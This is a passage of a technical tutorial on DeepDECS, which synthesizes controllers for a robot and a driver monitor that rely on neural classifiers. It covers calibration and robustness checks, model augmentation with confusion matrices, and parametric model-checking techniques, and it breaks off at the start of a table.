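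With two classes, only the gap *d* between the scores matters, and the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−*d*/*T*)). A gap of 3 gives a confidence of 0.95 if *T* = 1 and 0.82 if *T* = 2. The robot's check passes when the calibrated confidence is at least 0.8, meaning *d* is at least 1.39*T*. Changing *T* therefore moves this cut-off, but doesn't change the report or the ranking of inputs by confidence. DeepDECS would produce valid probabilities with any cut-off, because it counts the errors on each side, so calibration mainly helps the designer choose a sensible cut-off.

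Across all the test inputs, the check works well. The classifier was right on 95 per cent of the inputs that passed and 56 per cent of those that failed. But calibration describes average accuracy, and it can fail badly for one kind of report. Among the inputs that passed, only 65 per cent of the 3,568 collision reports were correct, although all of them had a calibrated confidence of at least 0.8.

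The likely reason is the mix of examples. Calinescu and colleagues describe collecting 10,000 examples with a collision and 10,000 without, and using 80 per cent for training and the rest for testing. That would leave 4,000 test examples, so the 49,000 in the matrices must come from another set. Only 11 per cent of those are collision courses. If we reweight the counts so that half the cases are collision courses, 93 per cent of the collision reports that passed are correct, as are 72 per cent of those that failed. Both figures are about what a calibrated classifier should achieve. The confidence values seem to suit the balanced training data, and are too high for alarms wherever collision courses are rarer. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution.

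Dividing by the total for each true class avoids this problem, but it does not make the check better at catching mistakes. The classifier's most dangerous errors were the 533 collision courses it missed. It was confident in about a third of these cases, and 180 passed the check.

### Local robustness

The second check tests whether a small change to the input could change the report. A classifier is locally robust at an input, within a radius ε, if it gives the same report for every input within distance ε of it. Calinescu and colleagues rescaled the inputs so that most run from −1 to 1, then set ε to 0.05. A change of 0.05 in one of the distances to the other agent corresponds to roughly half a unit, the radius of the robot.

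The check cannot try every input within that radius because there are infinitely many. Instead, it uses a method from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) that limits how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose the score for "clear" is 2.0, the score for "collision course" is 0.5, and neither can change by more than 10 per unit of distance between inputs. Within a radius of 0.05, each score can change by at most 0.5. In the worst case, "clear" falls to 1.5 and "collision course" rises to 1.0, so the network still reports "clear" and the input passes.

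In general, let *j* be the reported class and *K*ᵢ the limit for the score of class *i*, known as a Lipschitz bound. Leino and colleagues add an extra output to the network, equal to the largest value of

*z*ᵢ + (*K*ᵢ + *K*ⱼ)ε

over all the other classes *i*. If *z*ⱼ is greater than this, no other class can overtake *j* within the radius, and they prove that the network is then locally robust at that input.

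Each bound is the product of the most that each layer of the network can stretch the difference between two inputs. For three layers that each stretch a difference by at most 3, the bound is 27. The true limit may be much lower, because the difference that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. If the bound in the example above were 20 instead of 10, the check couldn't rule out that the scores cross, so the input would fail even if the network were robust there. The check can therefore reject a robust input, but it never accepts one that is not robust.

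Leino and colleagues train their networks to keep the bounds small, and report that the bounds for ordinary networks are far looser. Calinescu and colleagues added the extra output to a network they had already trained. Well over half of the robot's test inputs still passed the check, as did slightly under half of the driver monitor's, although loose bounds could easily have made it reject almost all of them.

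A classifier should be correct more often on inputs that pass the robustness check, because it is most likely to err near the boundary between classes, and these inputs are at least 0.05 from that boundary. But the proof guarantees only that the classifier's report would stay the same if the input changed by less than 0.05. For example, a network that always reported "clear" would be robust at every input and would miss every collision course.

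Calinescu and colleagues chose these two checks because they test different properties of a network. But for a two-class classifier whose bounds are the same for all inputs, as in the implementation of Leino and colleagues, both checks depend only on the gap between the input's two scores. An input passes the robustness check when this gap exceeds (*K*₁ + *K*₂)ε, and the confidence check when it is at least 1.39*T*. Any input that passes the stricter check therefore also passes the other, so the two checks sort inputs into three groups instead of four.

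This agrees with the results for the robot, where one of the four groups was empty. According to Calinescu and colleagues, no input passed the confidence check but failed the robustness check, which makes confidence the stricter test. Among inputs that passed only the robustness check, the classifier recognised 96 per cent of collision courses but only about half of the clear cases. For a clear case, then, robustness without confidence is hardly evidence of a correct report. The driver monitor has three classes, so its two checks need not be related in this way. It also had an empty group, but there every input that passed the robustness check also passed the confidence check.

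### Which errors to count

So far we have taken as given two classes, which separate robots on a collision course from those that are not. The robot's controller and its safety requirement both depend on exactly this distinction. Many perception systems have classes that fit the controller less well. Object detectors, for instance, find and name the objects in a scene, and engineers usually count their errors object by object.

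Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, argue that the classes in a confusion matrix should be the statements on which the controller acts. Their example is a car that must stop before a crossing if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. The correct action depends on whether anyone is there, not on how many people there are. A detector that finds four out of five pedestrians 20 metres ahead has made an error by the usual count, but the car will still stop as required.

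They therefore replace object classes with sets of true statements, such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle". These two statements give four possible classes: neither is true, only the first, only the second, or both. They also build a separate matrix for each ten-metre band of distance, because detector accuracy varies with distance and the car has to brake in time.

The measured errors depend on the size of the area each statement covers. If "there is a pedestrian" refers to a whole band around the car, a detector that finds someone behind the car but misses the person on the crossing counts as correct. Badithela and colleagues therefore divide each band into patches about as wide as a car and evaluate the statements for each patch. They tried all three ways of counting on a laser-scan detector, using 6,019 scans from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Their counts for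 the nearest ten metres give the following rates.

| What counts as one case | Cases | Pedestrian detected |
|---|---|---|
| Each pedestrian | 2,907 | 64% |
| Each distance band containing a pedestrian | 1,168 | 69% |
| Each car-width patch containing a pedestrian | 1,410 | 65% |

The same detector on the same scans thus has three different error rates. The order was the same when Badithela and colleagues used the matrices to calculate how likely the car was to stop correctly for a pedestrian. Counting by object gave the lowest probability, counting by patch a higher one, and counting by band the highest. They consider counting by object too pessimistic and counting by band too lenient. None of the results comes close to the safety a real car needs, partly because the calculation does not let the car track a pedestrian from one scan to the next.

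They also question the common practice of tuning a detector to miss as few pedestrians as possible. Such a detector raises more false alarms, which make the car stop when it should not. Their requirement counts a needless stop as a violation, so the best setting depends on how the controller responds to each kind of error and how the requirement counts it. The same is true of the robot. A classifier that always reported a collision course would never miss one, but a robot that relied on it would always wait until nobody was nearby and take far longer to arrive.

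One can also start from a requirement on the whole system and derive how accurate the detector must be. In one example, Badithela and colleagues require a car starting *d* units from the crossing to stop correctly for a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*). They find that the detector must recognise pedestrians with probability at least 1.02 − 0.063*d*, and never less than 0.6. At two units, the car must stop correctly 79 per cent of the time, which requires the detector to recognise 89 per cent of pedestrians. A team can test a detector against such a figure before connecting it to a car.

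Grouping by distance and grouping by check results both let the designer measure errors separately for inputs that differ in difficulty. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* similarly estimates a separate set of probabilities for each environmental condition. A controller can use such groups only if it can determine at runtime which one the current input belongs to. Check results are always available because the robot computes them itself, but detecting a condition such as poor light would need a separate sensor.

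## Adding the classifier's errors to the model

In the perfect-perception model, the controller's response depends on *k*, the robot's true situation. A real controller receives only the classifier's output and whether that output passed the runtime checks. DeepDECS, short for "deep-learning aware discrete-event controller synthesis", therefore measures the classifier's errors, adds them to the perfect-perception model, and then searches the resulting model for Pareto-optimal controllers. The designer supplies the perfect-perception model, the requirements in PCTL, a trained classifier and a representative test set.

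Calinescu and colleagues call the second stage model augmentation, and they have published a program that automates it. The program reads the perfect-perception model and the confusion matrices and writes a new PRISM model, so the designer doesn't have to write the more complicated model by hand. If the team later retrains the classifier, it can rerun the program with new counts and leave the original model unchanged.

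### The augmented model

A state of the new model is a tuple (*z*, *k*, *k̂*, *v*, *t*, *c*). The system state *z*, true class *k*, turn *t* and control setting *c* mean the same as before. The new parts are *k̂*, the class the classifier reported at the last observation, and *v*, the list of check results for that report. At the start, *k̂* equals *k* and every check result is "true". These values are placeholders, because in the robot model the first observation overwrites them before the controller makes any decision.

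The new transition probabilities depend on whose turn it is.

| Turn | What can change, apart from the turn | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| System (*t* = 1) | *z* | The same as in the perfect-perception model |
| Environment (*t* = 2) | *k*, *k̂* and *v* | The old probability of the new *k*, multiplied by *p*(*k*, *k̂*, *v*) |
| Controller (*t* = 3) | *c* | A controller parameter *x̂*(*z*, *k̂*, *v*, *c*, *c*′) |

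All other transitions have probability 0. The system's moves are unaffected because a wrong report does not by itself change how the robot drives or waits. In an observation, the environment first takes on a true class, as before, and the classifier and checks then respond to it with the probabilities estimated from the test set.

With one check, the robot's observation has eight possible outcomes instead of two. Given that another agent is nearby, their probabilities follow from the 0.25 probability of a collision course and the counts for the confidence check.

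| True situation | Report | Check | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Collision course | Passed | 0.25 × 0.410 | 0.102 |
| Collision course | Collision course | Failed | 0.25 × 0.496 | 0.124 |
| Collision course | Clear | Passed | 0.25 × 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Collision course | Clear | Failed | 0.25 × 0.063 | 0.016 |
| Clear | Collision course | Passed | 0.75 × 0.029 | 0.022 |
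| Clear | Collision course | Failed | 0.75 × 0.195 | 0.146 |
| Clear | Clear | Passed | 0.75 × 0.579 | 0.434 |
| Clear | Clear | Failed | 0.75 × 0.198 | 0.148 |

The controller's commands change to match. In place of one command for *k* = 1 and one for *k* = 2, there are now four, one for each combination of report and check result. The command for a collision report that passed the check is

`[decide] t=3 & khat=1 & v=true -> x1true:(wait'=true) + (1-x1true):(wait'=false);`

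The true class *k* appears neither in the condition nor in the parameter's name, so the controller is equally likely to wait in two states that differ only in *k*. Collision courses produce more collision reports, so the decision is still statistically related to the true situation, but only through the report and the check results.

The true class has to stay in the model because the requirements refer to it. The new model therefore copies all labels and rewards from the old one, and these still depend on the true situation. For example, the third row of the table describes a robot that is on a collision course while the classifier confidently reports "clear". This happens with probability 0.8 × 0.008, or about 0.006, each time the robot looks for another agent. If the robot then proceeds, it collides, and the collision lowers the controller's probability of success.

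Calinescu and colleagues prove four theorems about the method. The first is that augmentation always gives a valid parametric Markov chain whose decisions do not depend on the true class in any other way. To prove validity, they show that the probabilities out of every state add up to 1. On the system's turn, the new model keeps the old model's probabilities. On the environment's turn, it splits each old outcome into several parts whose shares add up to 1, because the estimates for each true class do. On the controller's turn, the parameters add up to 1 by definition.

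Checks add parameters to the model. The robot's controller has two parameters with perfect perception or without any checks, four with one check and eight with two. The growth matters more for the driver-alert system, where a deterministic controller chooses one of eight settings for each combination of report and check results. The number of possible controllers rises from 512 to 8⁶, or 262,144, with one check and to 8¹², or about 69 billion, with two. A partially observable Markov decision process could represent the same choices, but Calinescu and colleagues found that tools for such processes could not handle the combinations of constraints and objectives they needed.

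### Averaging over reports

Although the new model is larger, no new formulas are needed to evaluate a controller in it. Suppose it is the controller's turn and the true class is *k*. The observation just before produced the report *k̂* and check results *v* with probability *p*(*k*, *k̂*, *v*). The controller now changes its setting from *c* to *c*′ with a probability that depends on *k̂* and *v*. Adding up over all reports and check results gives the total probability of this change:

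*x*(*z*, *k*, *c*, *c*′) = Σ *p*(*k*, *k̂*, *v*) *x̂*(*z*, *k̂*, *v*, *c*, *c*′),

where the sum runs over every *k̂* and *v*. This is a weighted average of the controller's responses.

The report has no effect after the decision, because the system's moves do not depend on it and the next observation replaces it. If we recorded only *z*, *k*, *t* and *c*, we could not tell this robot from one with perfect perception that used the averaged probabilities. The two robots therefore have the same probability of success and expected time.

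For the robot without checks, let *a* be the probability of waiting after a collision report and *b* the probability of waiting after a "clear" report. The classifier's error rates then give

*w*₁ = 0.905*a* + 0.095*b*

*w*₂ = 0.224*a* + 0.776*b*.

A robot that waits exactly when the classifier reports a collision course has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so *w*₁ = 0.905 and *w*₂ = 0.224. It behaves like a robot that always knows whether it is on a collision course but sometimes ignores that knowledge.

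The averages are correct only if the classifier's errors depend solely on the current true class. An agent that has caused one false alarm may well cause another when the robot looks again. The robot would then wait longer than the model predicts.

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already used a special case of this identity to analyse a car approaching a pavement that may have a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on it. To find the probability that the car makes a particular move, they add up the confusion-matrix entries of the observations that lead its controller to make that move. For example, if the controller drives on after observing either "object" or "empty", the probability of driving on when there is a pedestrian is the sum of the probabilities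 of those two misreadings. The averaging identity reduces to such a sum when every controller parameter is 0 or 1.

Badithela and colleagues start from a finished controller and assume that the true situation stays the same during a run, so they build a separate Markov chain for each situation. In DeepDECS, the environment can change between observations and the controller's responses are still unknown, so a single identity describes every possible controller.

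Calinescu and colleagues state that the two models agree on every PCTL formula, which is slightly too broad. PCTL lets one probability formula contain another, and the value of such a nested formula can differ between the two models. An example is the probability that the robot ever reaches a state in which it is not yet set to wait, but has at least a 0.95 chance of switching to "wait" in the next step. With perfect perception and the averaged values above, this probability is 0, because the chance of switching is never more than 0.905. With the classifier it is about 0.32, because the robot always switches to "wait" after a collision report. The models do agree on formulas without such nesting, including all the requirements for the robot and the driver-alert system.

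### Limits of imperfect perception

The second theorem states that imperfect perception offers no advantage over perfect perception. For every controller that acts on reports and meets the constraints, some perfect-perception controller also meets them and has the same values for all objectives. The proof uses the averaging identity. The averaged probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across all possible settings, so they define a valid perfect-perception controller.

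A designer can use this theorem to rule out a project early. Even with perfect perception, the robot needs at least 10.83 time units to succeed with probability 0.9. If a customer required that probability within 10.5 time units, no classifier would be good enough, and the team would have to change something else, such as the robot's speed.

The perfect-perception controller in this theorem may have to be probabilistic, even if the one that acts on reports is deterministic. For example, a robot that waits only after collision reports that pass the confidence check succeeds with probability 0.869 and takes 10.84 time units on average. No deterministic controller with perfect perception matches or dominates this result, because the one that never waits is less safe and the others are slower. If a designer compares deterministic controllers in both models, the classifier could therefore seem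 to offer trade-offs that perfect perception does not.

The converse of the second theorem is false, because the third theorem establishes that some perfect-perception controllers have no equivalent that acts on reports. There are infinitely many of them whenever two true classes can produce the same report with the same check results. For example, with perfect perception the robot can wait on every collision course and never otherwise, so that *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 0. But collision courses sometimes produce "clear" reports, so a controller acting on reports can reach *w*₁ = 1 only by waiting after both kinds of report, which makes *w*₂ = 1 too. The robot then never collides, but it waits until nobody is nearby, which takes 29.95 time units on average instead of 11.2.

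The general proof follows the same steps and shows that no controller acting on reports has the same averaged parameters. This alone does not rule out a controller with different averaged parameters but the same objective values. In the robot model, no such controller exists, because the probability of success and the expected time together determine *w*₁ and *w*₂.

A classifier that makes errors can still allow perfect perception, as long as no combination of report and check results occurs for more than one true class. A two-class classifier that was always wrong would meet this condition, and the controller could reverse every report to get the true class.

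The robot's options can also be drawn as points in a square, with *w*₁ on one axis and *w*₂ on the other. A controller with perfect perception can reach any point in the square. Without any information about the other agent's course, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must be equal, so the controller can reach only the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With the classifier's reports, it can reach any point in the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.905, 0.224), (1, 1) and (0.095, 0.776), which covers 68 per cent of the square. Adding the confidence check extends the region to 78 per cent, but the corner (1, 0), where the robot waits exactly when it should, remains outside.

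### What an extra check can cost

The fourth theorem states that adding a check never makes the best available controllers worse, because whatever a controller achieves with *n* checks, some controller with *n* + 1 checks achieves too. Calinescu and colleagues prove this by having the old controller respond the same way whether the new check passes or fails. For each true class and report, the probabilities for the new check's two results add up to the old probability, so the averaged parameters do not change. A check that returned "true" or "false" at random would bring no improvement, but they expect the synthesis to ignore it automatically.

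This argument assumes that the probabilities in the model are the true ones. In practice they are estimates, and each new check divides the same test inputs among up to twice as many groups. The robot's test set contains 533 collision courses that the classifier missed, so the standard error of the overall miss rate is about 4 per cent of its value. Only 180 of these passed the confidence check, so the standard error for the probability of such a miss is about 7 per cent of its value. A test set of 4,000 inputs with the same proportions would contain only about 15 such cases, and the standard error would be about a quarter of the estimate.

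Even a random check can then make the calculated probability of success too high. It might by chance split the 533 missed collision courses into 280 that passed and 253 that failed. The model would treat "clear" reports that passed as riskier than those that failed, and the search could exploit this difference by selecting a controller that waits more often after a pass. The difference would not exist in operation, so a controller chosen to meet the 0.9 minimum exactly could fall below it.

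The problem is worst for combinations that never occur in the test set. If no missed collision course passed a check, the estimated probability would be 0, and the model would treat a "clear" report that passed as completely safe. But with no such case among 459 collision courses, roughly the number in a test set of 4,000, the true probability could still be as high as about 0.65 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

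PRISM's *Autonomous drone* tutorial introduces the use of ranges instead of single numbers. If the designer uses ranges, the guarantee has to hold for the worst values in them. Smaller groups have wider ranges, so an extra check can make the guaranteed figures worse, and the fourth theorem no longer applies. The designer would then have to weigh the information from a check against the loss of precision.

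More test data reduce random errors in the estimates, but do not help if the error rates change, as they did for Fan and Lin's classifier. Their model gave the robot a 93.5 per cent probability of success with the original error rates, but only 78.8 per cent with the new rates and the same controller. The probability fell because a robot that followed the classifier's reports now waited more often when the way was clear than when it was not.

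### The robot with its own classifier

Putting the averaged values of *w*₁ and *w*₂ into the formulas for perfect perception gives the robot's options. The results below are calculated from the published counts and use the same definition of a collision as those formulas.

The simplest controller waits exactly when the classifier reports a collision course. With *w*₁ = 0.905 and *w*₂ = 0.224, the probability that the robot sets off after a given look is

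*D* = 1 − 0.2 × 0.905 − 0.6 × 0.224 = 0.685.

The controller succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.095 / 0.685, or about 0.972, and its expected time is 12.32. With perfect perception, the corresponding controller never collides and has an expected time of 11.2. Most of the extra time comes from false alarms.

This controller is well above the 0.9 minimum, so a designer who cares more about speed can let the robot wait less often. It should first give up waits after collision reports that fail the confidence check, since these are the less reliable ones. Suppose the robot always waits after collision reports that pass the check, waits half the time after those that fail it, and proceeds after every "clear" report. The averaging identity gives

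*w*₁ = 0.410 + 0.5 × 0.496 = 0.657

*w*₂ = 0.029 + 0.5 × 0.195 = 0.127.

The robot then succeeds with probability about 0.9135 and takes 11.48 time units on average.

Without the check, the robot has to treat all collision reports alike. To reach the same probability of success, it must wait after about 73.8 per cent of them, which gives *w*₁ = 0.668 and *w*₂ = 0.165. Its expected time is 11.69. Compared with the robot that has the check, it waits about as often on a collision course but more often when the way is clear. The check saves 0.21 time units, about a quarter of the 0.81 that perfect perception would save at this level of success.

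The same reasoning gives the best controller for any required probability of success. Needless waits make the robot slower and never safer, so waiting should be prioritised after the observations that collision courses produce most often relative to clear cases. The order is collision reports that passed the check, collision reports that failed it, "clear" reports that failed it and "clear" reports that passed it. The robot should wait after one kind of observation only if it always waits after the kinds earlier in this order. This rule gives the following shortest expected times.

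| Required success | No information about course | Report only | Report and check | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 20.21 | 11.54 | 11.29 | 10.83 |
| 0.95 | 25.08 | 12.08 | 12.00 | 11.02 |
| 0.972 | 27.22 | 12.32 | 12.32 | 11.10 |
| 0.99 | 28.98 | 23.59 | 16.18 | 11.16 |
| 1 | 29.95 | 29.95 | 29.95 | 11.20 |

At the 0.9 minimum, even this rather inaccurate classifier lowers the robot's figure most of the way from 20.21 to the 10.83 of perfect perception. The check adds only a slight improvement. At 0.972, the check makes practically no difference, because the best controller waits after nearly every collision report, whether or not the report passed it.

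Above that level, the robot also has to wait after some "clear" reports, and the check becomes much more valuable. Without the check, the robot must wait after 86 per cent of all "clear" reports to succeed with probability 0.99. With it, the robot can always wait after the less reliable reports and proceed after about 70 per cent of the others, which saves more than seven time units. This saving depends heavily on the estimate from the 180 missed collision courses that passed the check, so a designer relying on this saving would need a large test set.

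## Computing what a candidate controller achieves

The formulas for the robot's probability of success and expected time are short enough to derive by hand. Few models are that simple, and a search for good controllers may have to evaluate thousands of candidates. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do these calculations automatically. The simplest approach is to check one controller at a time, but related techniques can derive a formula that covers every controller, or prove that a range of controllers meets a requirement.

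### Checking one controller

Once every controller parameter has a value, the probability of reaching a goal comes from a set of linear equations with one unknown for each state. The probability is 1 in a goal state and 0 in a state from which the goal is out of reach. For any other state *s*,

*p*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) *p*(*s*′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′.

Take the robot that has no runtime checks and waits exactly when its classifier reports a collision course. If we merge the intermediate steps, the robot can be in three situations before it sets off: looking for another agent, on a collision course, or near an agent but with a clear way. Its probabilities of success from these situations satisfy

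*look* = 0.2 + 0.2 *course* + 0.6 *clear*

*course* = 0.905 *look*

*clear* = 0.776 + 0.224 *look*.

The standalone 0.2 is the chance that nobody is nearby. The second equation has no term for proceeding, because a robot that proceeds on a collision course cannot succeed. Substituting the last two equations into the first gives *look* = 0.6656 / 0.6846 = 0.972, as before.

A model checker must first search the chain for states that cannot reach the goal, because the equations alone may not determine their values. For example, if a robot always waits for an agent who never leaves, the equation is *p* = *p*, which any number satisfies, although the correct value is 0.

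Expected rewards satisfy equations of the same form, except that each state adds the average reward of its next step. These equations have a finite solution only if the chain reaches the goal with probability 1, so a robot that might never arrive has an infinite expected arrival time. A requirement with a deadline of *k* steps is easier to check, because the program only applies the probability equations *k* times, starting from 1 in the goal states and 0 elsewhere.

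The same repetition can approximate the probability without a deadline, and large models often need it because exact elimination takes too long. The program applies the equations until the values barely change, which can happen before they are close to the true answer. Suppose the system moves from a state to the goal with probability 10⁻⁷ per step and otherwise stays in that state. The true probability of reaching the goal is 1, but a program that starts from 0 and stops when the change falls below 10⁻⁶ will return almost 0. For a safety guarantee, a designer should use an exact solver or an iteration that also bounds the answer from above.

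### Removing states until a formula remains

Parametric model checking solves the equations while leaving the parameters as unknowns. Most tools do this by state elimination, which removes the intermediate states one at a time. Before removing a state, the tool connects each state that leads into it directly to each state that follows it. The probability of each new transition is the product of the probabilities on the path it replaces. If a state has a transition to itself with probability *q*, the tool deletes this loop and divides the probabilities of the state's other transitions by 1 − *q*, because the run must eventually leave the state.

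With perfect perception, the robot waits with probability *w*₁ when it is on a collision course and *w*₂ when the way is clear. The table shows how the transitions out of "looking" change as the program removes the other two situations.

| Step | Back to looking | Safe arrival | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Remove "on collision course" | 0.2*w*₁ | 0.2 | 0.2(1 − *w*₁) |
| Remove "clear" | 0.2*w*₁ + 0.6*w*₂ | 0.8 − 0.6*w*₂ | 0.2(1 − *w*₁) |
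| Remove the loop | none | (0.8 − 0.6*w*₂)/*D* | 0.2(1 − *w*₁)/*D* |

Here *D* = 1 − 0.2*w*₁ − 0.6*w*₂, so the last row matches the earlier formula for success. For a robot with a classifier and one check, the formula is a ratio of two linear expressions in the controller's four waiting probabilities.

Formulas are often much longer. Suppose a run must complete *n* steps and fails at step *i* with unknown probability *x*ᵢ. Its probability of success is (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₙ). As Jansen and colleagues point out, this has 2ⁿ terms when multiplied out, which means 8 terms for three parameters and over a million for twenty. A program could leave this product factored, but when runs can return to earlier states, it has to add fractions with different denominators, which mixes the factors together.

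In the worst case, a single elimination step doubles the degree of the polynomials. Cancelling common factors keeps the fractions smaller, but finding those factors is slow. The total work can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, though only polynomially with the number of states. It also depends heavily on the order in which the program removes states. Finding the best order is NP-hard for a closely related problem about finite automata, so tools rely on rules of thumb, such as counting the transitions into each state.

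Large models with few parameters can therefore be manageable. Jansen and colleagues report a circuit model with about 300,000 states whose formula had 4,640 terms and took about 90 seconds to compute. With such a formula, a designer can evaluate new controllers without solving the equations again. This advantage disappears if the formula has millions of terms.

### Splitting the chain into fragments

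One remedy is to produce a list of short formulas instead of a single formula. *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation* (Fang, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2021) splits the chain into fragments that runs can enter through only one state. For each fragment, the method derives formulas for the probabilities of leaving through each exit. It then replaces the fragment with a single state and analyses the much smaller chain that results. Some of the formulas use the values of others, which saves space for the same reason that (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₙ) is shorter than its expansion.

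Many chains do not divide neatly, so the program adds auxiliary states or bypasses existing ones without changing the probabilities of reaching the goal. It cannot split a group of states that all lead directly to one another.

The main example is a currency-trading system that calls web services and may retry them when they fail. One version has only 29 states, yet neither PRISM nor Storm produced a formula for its probability of success within an hour. The new program divided this version into 13 fragments and produced formulas in 4.4 seconds. The formulas contain 1,456 arithmetic operations, and a computer evaluated them in 0.002 seconds.

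Fang and colleagues also tested other versions of this system and a family of vending machines. The table gives some of their times, with a limit of one hour.

| Model | States | Fragmentation | Storm | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, one service per task | 11 | 2.6 s | 0.02 s | 0.5 s |
| Trading, random choice of five services | 41 | 10.7 s | 620 s | no result |
| Trading, five services with retries | 65 | 1,562 s | no result | no result |
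| Vending machine, 1% of parameters kept | 92 | 40 s | 0.002 s | 0.2 s |
| Vending machine, 50% of parameters kept | 92 | 70 s | 1,674 s | 106 s |
| Vending machine, all parameters kept | 92 | 93 s | no result | no result |

Fragmentation produced formulas for all 21 versions of the trading system, while Storm produced them for 8 and PRISM for 4. But it was far slower on the easy models, where splitting the chain takes more time than it saves. It would not help with the robot, whose formula is already short.

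### One good controller, or a proof about many

A program can search for a controller that meets a requirement by guessing parameter values and checking the resulting chain. Any method of guessing will do, even one without guarantees, because the check establishes whether the controller meets the requirement. Jansen and colleagues report that particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of guesses towards the best ones found so far, can handle millions of states but becomes inefficient beyond about ten parameters.

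Methods that use the structure of the equations can handle many more parameters. One of them replaces the equations near the current guess with linear approximations, solves this easier problem, and model-checks the new guess. If the new guess is no better, it searches closer to the old one. This method has found suitable values in chains with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands of parameters.

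Testing individual parameter values cannot prove that no suitable controller exists, however many fail. It also cannot show that the values near a successful one are safe, which matters if the robot can reproduce the chosen probabilities only approximately. Both conclusions require a proof about a whole region of parameter values. In principle, a solver for polynomial inequalities can provide one, but in practice this works only when there are few parameters.

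Parameter lifting, which Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models*, scales better by making the problem simpler and more pessimistic. It gives every state its own copy of each parameter, so a parameter that occurs in several states may take a different value in each. The highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the goal then occur when each copy is at one end of its range. This is because, if all copies but one are fixed, the probability is a ratio of two linear functions of the remaining copy and is therefore monotonic across that copy's range.

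The result is a Markov decision process, a model in which some states offer a choice between several sets of probabilities. Model checkers can compute the lowest and highest probability of success over all these choices. Every controller in the region meets the requirement if the lowest probability does, and none meets it if the highest probability falls short.

For the robot without checks, let *a* again be the probability of waiting after a collision report and *b* the probability of waiting after a "clear" report. Every controller with *a* between 0.7 and 0.9 and *b* between 0.05 and 0.1 succeeds with probability at least 0.9, since the worst of them, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1, reaches 0.902. But testing this claim by lifting is inconclusive, because lifting also allows a robot that uses *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.05 when it is on a collision course, and *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 when the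 way is clear. This robot succeeds with probability only 0.897.

No real controller could behave like this, because it would have to know the true situation. Smaller regions allow fewer of these impossible combinations. If the designer divides the range of *a* into four equal parts and tests each separately, all four pass, which proves the claim for the whole region.

The same example shows why lifting suits small regions better than a whole DeepDECS design space. The controller cannot observe the true class, so the augmented model shares parameters between states that differ only in that class. Lifting removes this sharing. If *a* and *b* can take almost any value from 0 to 1, the robot in the lifted model can wait on nearly every collision course and almost never otherwise, as it could with perfect perception.

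Quatmann and colleagues analysed an anonymity protocol using a model with 8.4 million states and two parameters, and classified at least 95 per cent of the parameter space in under nine minutes. A smaller version with about 100,000 states took them 6 seconds, whereas the best time from PRISM and the similar tool PARAM was about 34 minutes. Adding parameters slowed the analysis much more than adding states. A model of a file-transfer protocol with 20,744 states took 8 seconds with two parameters but did not finish within an hour with four. Even a version with 1,304 states and four parameters required about 1.25 million regions.

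Lifting is also not always the best choice for small models. On a 33-state model of a self-stabilising distributed system, Jansen and colleagues found that lifting classified 64 per cent of the parameter space within milliseconds, but only another 2 per cent in the following hour. Solvers for polynomial inequalities classified 99 per cent within 15 seconds.

### Controllers that cannot see the whole state

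The standard model for control problems with hidden states, such as the robot's, is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Each state of a POMDP produces an observation. A controller cannot distinguish states that produce the same observation, but it can remember earlier ones. A finite-state controller does this with a fixed number of memory nodes. It chooses an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the current node and observation, and then chooses its next node.

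In *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017) proved that finding such a controller is equivalent to finding parameter values for a parametric Markov chain. Each state of the chain combines a state of the POMDP with a memory node. Suppose the controller chooses an action with probability *p*, the action leads to a given state with probability 0.6, and the controller then moves to a given memory node with probability *q*. The chain makes the corresponding transition with probability 0.6*pq*. States with the same observation and memory node share their parameters, just as states that differ only in the true class do in DeepDECS. Each choice of parameter values corresponds to one controller.

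Conversely, a chain in which each parameter *x* appears only as *x* or 1 − *x* is equivalent to a POMDP with the same number of states and one observation per parameter. More general control problems can be reduced to this form, so neither kind of problem is fundamentally easier than the other.

Both are hard because Markov chains can encode polynomials. For instance, *x* − *x*² is the probability that a coin with unknown bias *x* lands heads and then tails. More complicated polynomials need more coins and some rescaling, but Jansen and colleagues describe how to convert any polynomial inequality into a question about reaching a goal with a given probability. The conversion works even for chains without loops. The problem is therefore NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP.

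These results concern the worst case, and some particular cases, such as the robot problem, are easy. But if the controller may have unlimited memory, it is undecidable whether any controller reaches the goal with the required probability, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

### What memory can add

A DeepDECS controller keeps no record of earlier reports beyond its current setting. Even a perfect search would therefore find only controllers that are Pareto-optimal among those with the same limited memory.

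In the robot model, controllers without memory can do as well as controllers with memory. Whether another agent is nearby and on a collision course is determined independently each time the robot looks, so earlier reports carry no information about the present situation. For any controller with memory, a controller without memory that matches its average frequency of waiting after each kind of observation has the same expected number of looks, waits and collisions. This holds even if the controller with memory is more likely to wait on its fifth look than on its first.

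Real agents do not appear and disappear at random between looks. Suppose instead that the robot always looks at the same agent twice before deciding whether to wait or proceed, that the agent stays on course, and that the classifier's errors on the two looks are independent. Using the error rates without checks, a controller can then choose among the following rules.

| Rule | Proceeds on a collision course | Waits when the way is clear |
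|---|---|---|
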